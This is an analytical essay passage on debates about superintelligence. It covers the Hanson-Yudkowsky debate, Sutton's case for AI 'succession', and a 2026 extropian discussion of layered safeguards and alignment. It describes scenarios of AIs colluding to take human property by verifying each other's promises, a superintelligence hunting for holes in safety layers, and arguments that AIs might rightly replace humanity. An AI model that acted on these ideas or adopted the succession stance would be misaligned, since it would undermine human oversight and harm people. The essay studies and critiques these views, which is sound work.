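In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Their posts later appeared as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind and would not need courts. Hanson, who had never relied on machines being kind, expected many AIs to develop gradually within the existing economy, making contracts and owning property under the same laws as humans. He therefore thought shared law mattered more than shared values.

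Even if Hanson was right about the number of AIs, they might find another way to trust one another. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that an agent that wanted partners could make keeping its promises one of its final goals, then let the others inspect its mind to confirm this. Hanson had argued in 1994 that AIs would hesitate to rob humans because each would fear being the next victim. A group of AIs could remove that fear by promising to rob only humans and verifying one another's promises. The risk of setting a precedent would then be almost zero, so even a small amount of human property would be worth taking.

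The method works only if AIs can inspect one another's reasoning. Yudkowsky now complains that people cannot inspect the reasoning of language models, and if AIs of this kind were equally opaque to one another, they might still need courts. The opacity that makes Yudkowsky consider the machines dangerous would then make humans safer under Hanson's shared institutions. This protection would last only until a person or an AI worked out how to inspect these systems.

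### The new defenders of succession

Moravec's idea that machines might rightly take humanity's place has gained influential defenders. The writer David A. Price called them the "Cheerful Apocalyptics" in a *Wall Street Journal* essay. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes his account of Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. Price considered this a niche position in AI. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* names Richard Sutton as a distinguished advocate of it. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor, in 2025.

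In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton argued that succession was inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no government or consensus that could prevent it, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said the successors would be either AIs or technologically augmented humans, so his argument is compatible with Kurzweil's merger. The argument doesn't cover how the successors will treat everyone else, and Sutton acknowledged that the outcome could be good or bad.

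Sutton nevertheless encouraged people to feel positive about it. He saw the arrival of designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He said it was "our choice" whether to regard these minds as our offspring and take pride in them, or to be horrified. Moravec had thought machines were our children because they would learn from us, whereas for Sutton the relationship depends on how people decide to see it. That makes it even less useful as evidence that the machines will be kind to people.

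Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over governments or atom bombs anyway. He thought humanity's record was "pretty bad", which made him open to change. Patel said that a Russian who wanted change before the revolution should still have asked what kind. He suggested giving AIs good values the way parents give them to children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on, but accepted that people should try to teach general principles.

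Sutton also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is a large concession, because succession is inevitable only if it would happen whether or not people consented.

He has been more confident elsewhere. The National University of Singapore's *NUS News* reports that he predicted superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argues that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical and that they might eventually assert their place as our successors. The extropians had the same argument about slavery in 1993.

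Sutton's slides on the Future of Life Institute's website include charts of falling computer prices that he credits to Moravec (1998), but he didn't mention Moravec when he discussed succession with Patel. Others have kept Moravec's vocabulary. In a comment on Goertzel's article, Giulio Prisco, a writer and former subscriber to the Extropians list, called giving birth to "our AGI and then ASI mind children" a cosmic destiny and duty. He thought the universe would provide for both them and us, whereas Moravec had expected his mind children to consume the Earth.

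In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that such views appeal to people because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and it hurts less to believe that replacement by AI would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit therefore expects such beliefs to spread. The explanation fits Yudkowsky, who in 1998 consoled himself with the thought that humanity might die in creating something better. It doesn't show that the belief is false, and the same wish to feel better might also lead people to believe that everything will be fine.

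### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a futurist who had also been prominent on the Extropians list, met online for an unmoderated discussion. In *AI and Human Change* (2025), Vita-More had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views". Prisco, who acknowledges that he belongs to the transhumanist camp, gave an account of the discussion in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary of the recording. Neither is a transcript, so the exact wording of some remarks is uncertain.

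In 2000, Yudkowsky said that an AI would have friendliness "because the programming team put it there". By 2026, in Prisco's paraphrase, he considered Friendly AI a failed project. He had wanted to design a mind from scratch whose workings its makers understood, but the field turned to "black box" systems, which developers train without being able to read what the systems have learned. When Max More asked whether the danger was specific to current methods, Yudkowsky answered that any black-box method would lead to similar problems, and that he had become more pessimistic even about transparent designs after watching how people handled opaque ones.

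More did not see why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against humans. He also asked why they would not settle for a result that was good enough. Yudkowsky replied that "something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you", would treat you much as a machine with one objective would. This answers the suggestion that complicated goals are safer than simple ones. More has a better argument if even a few AIs care about people. On Yudkowsky's own figure for the sunlight that reaches Earth, an AI that owned a thousandth of the Sun's output could buy the Earth's share more than two million times over:

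10⁻³ / (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 2.2 million.

It would have to be strong enough for the others to trade with it rather than take what it owned, and somebody would have to make it care.

Sandberg hoped to get by with approximate safety. He recommended the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If five safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one such action in 100,000 gets through. After 100,000 attempts, though, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

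1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

A superintelligence would also look for the holes instead of trying actions at random. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, but thought the practical question was whether people could add enough of them. Adding layers may work against human criminals who use AI, a danger he took very seriously, because defenders can repair a hole after someone finds it.

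Vita-More proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to the preferences of machines. She compared this to leaving some money on the table so that others will want to trade with you again. The proposal does not explain how to make a machine that will leave something for people once it is the stronger party, though it is good advice for dealing with partners who can go elsewhere, and it might be right on moral grounds if machines have interests. Her main criticism of Yudkowsky, on her Human+ AI Project page, is that the paperclip example assumes rigid goals, ignores feedback and oversight, and treats a possibility as inevitable. She is right that the example cannot establish how likely disaster is, but Bostrom had used it to show that intelligence alone would not prevent disaster.

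More repeated his argument from 2000 that delay causes deaths. Yet Prisco's *A conversation with Max More* describes a separate conversation in which More doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon. If he is right, halting this kind of AI would save few lives but would also cause few deaths, because the cures would not have arrived in the meantime. His fear that only an authoritarian world regime could prevent AI development is a stronger objection to a halt. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in a country that defied it. In 2000, Leitl had talked about bombing AI researchers, while Yudkowsky was planning to build a superintelligence.

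Yudkowsky did have some hope for making humans more intelligent. Many humans start out friendly, he said, and one can tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has worked. He was also open to Sandberg's suggestion of copying human brains into computers, and imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one member of the group, watch for changes and proceed carefully. This approach is close to what Vinge favoured in 1993. It also reverses Yudkowsky's 1999 view, when he trusted the AI he was designing more than himself. A modified upload could still deceive the other 99, but they would at least have started with a mind whose motives they understood from their own experience.

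### Paradise, religion and the extropians' replies

Some critics see the whole period as a religious dream in technical language. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) presents Moravec and Kurzweil as futurists who imagined a "fantastic paradise" in which robotics and AI improve humanity and the world. On the podcast The Gray Area, the journalist Sigal Samuel traced the present enthusiasm for succession to old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

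The forecasts do resemble religion, since Moravec and Kurzweil both offered people a way to outlive their bodies. But "paradise" is a poor description of what Moravec predicted, because he expected machines to eventually overrun the Earth, and even Kurzweil admitted that nobody could guarantee the values of future AI. Critics who leave out these warnings make both men look more confident than they were. An accurate comparison with religion would only help explain why people find a forecast attractive, and critics would still have to examine the forecast itself.

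In the 1990s, More contrasted extropian optimism with religious faith, and he still objects to how others describe the movement. In September 2025 he answered the journalist Matt Taibbi and Aaron Kheriaty in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, under the heading "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism". In their conversation, he and Prisco also defended the extropians' record as forecasters, noting that the list had discussed digital currencies and smart contracts long before most people had heard of them. That is a fair claim, but predicting inventions is a different task from predicting the goals of a superintelligence.

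The podcast episode *The AI Doomers* explores how extreme techno-optimists came to fear superintelligence. More and Vita-More both appear in it, although neither came to fear it themselves. Prisco found the extropians' timetables unrealistic when he first read them, but recent progress in AI has made him much more optimistic. More has become less optimistic and now expects regulation and culture to slow the spread of new technologies.
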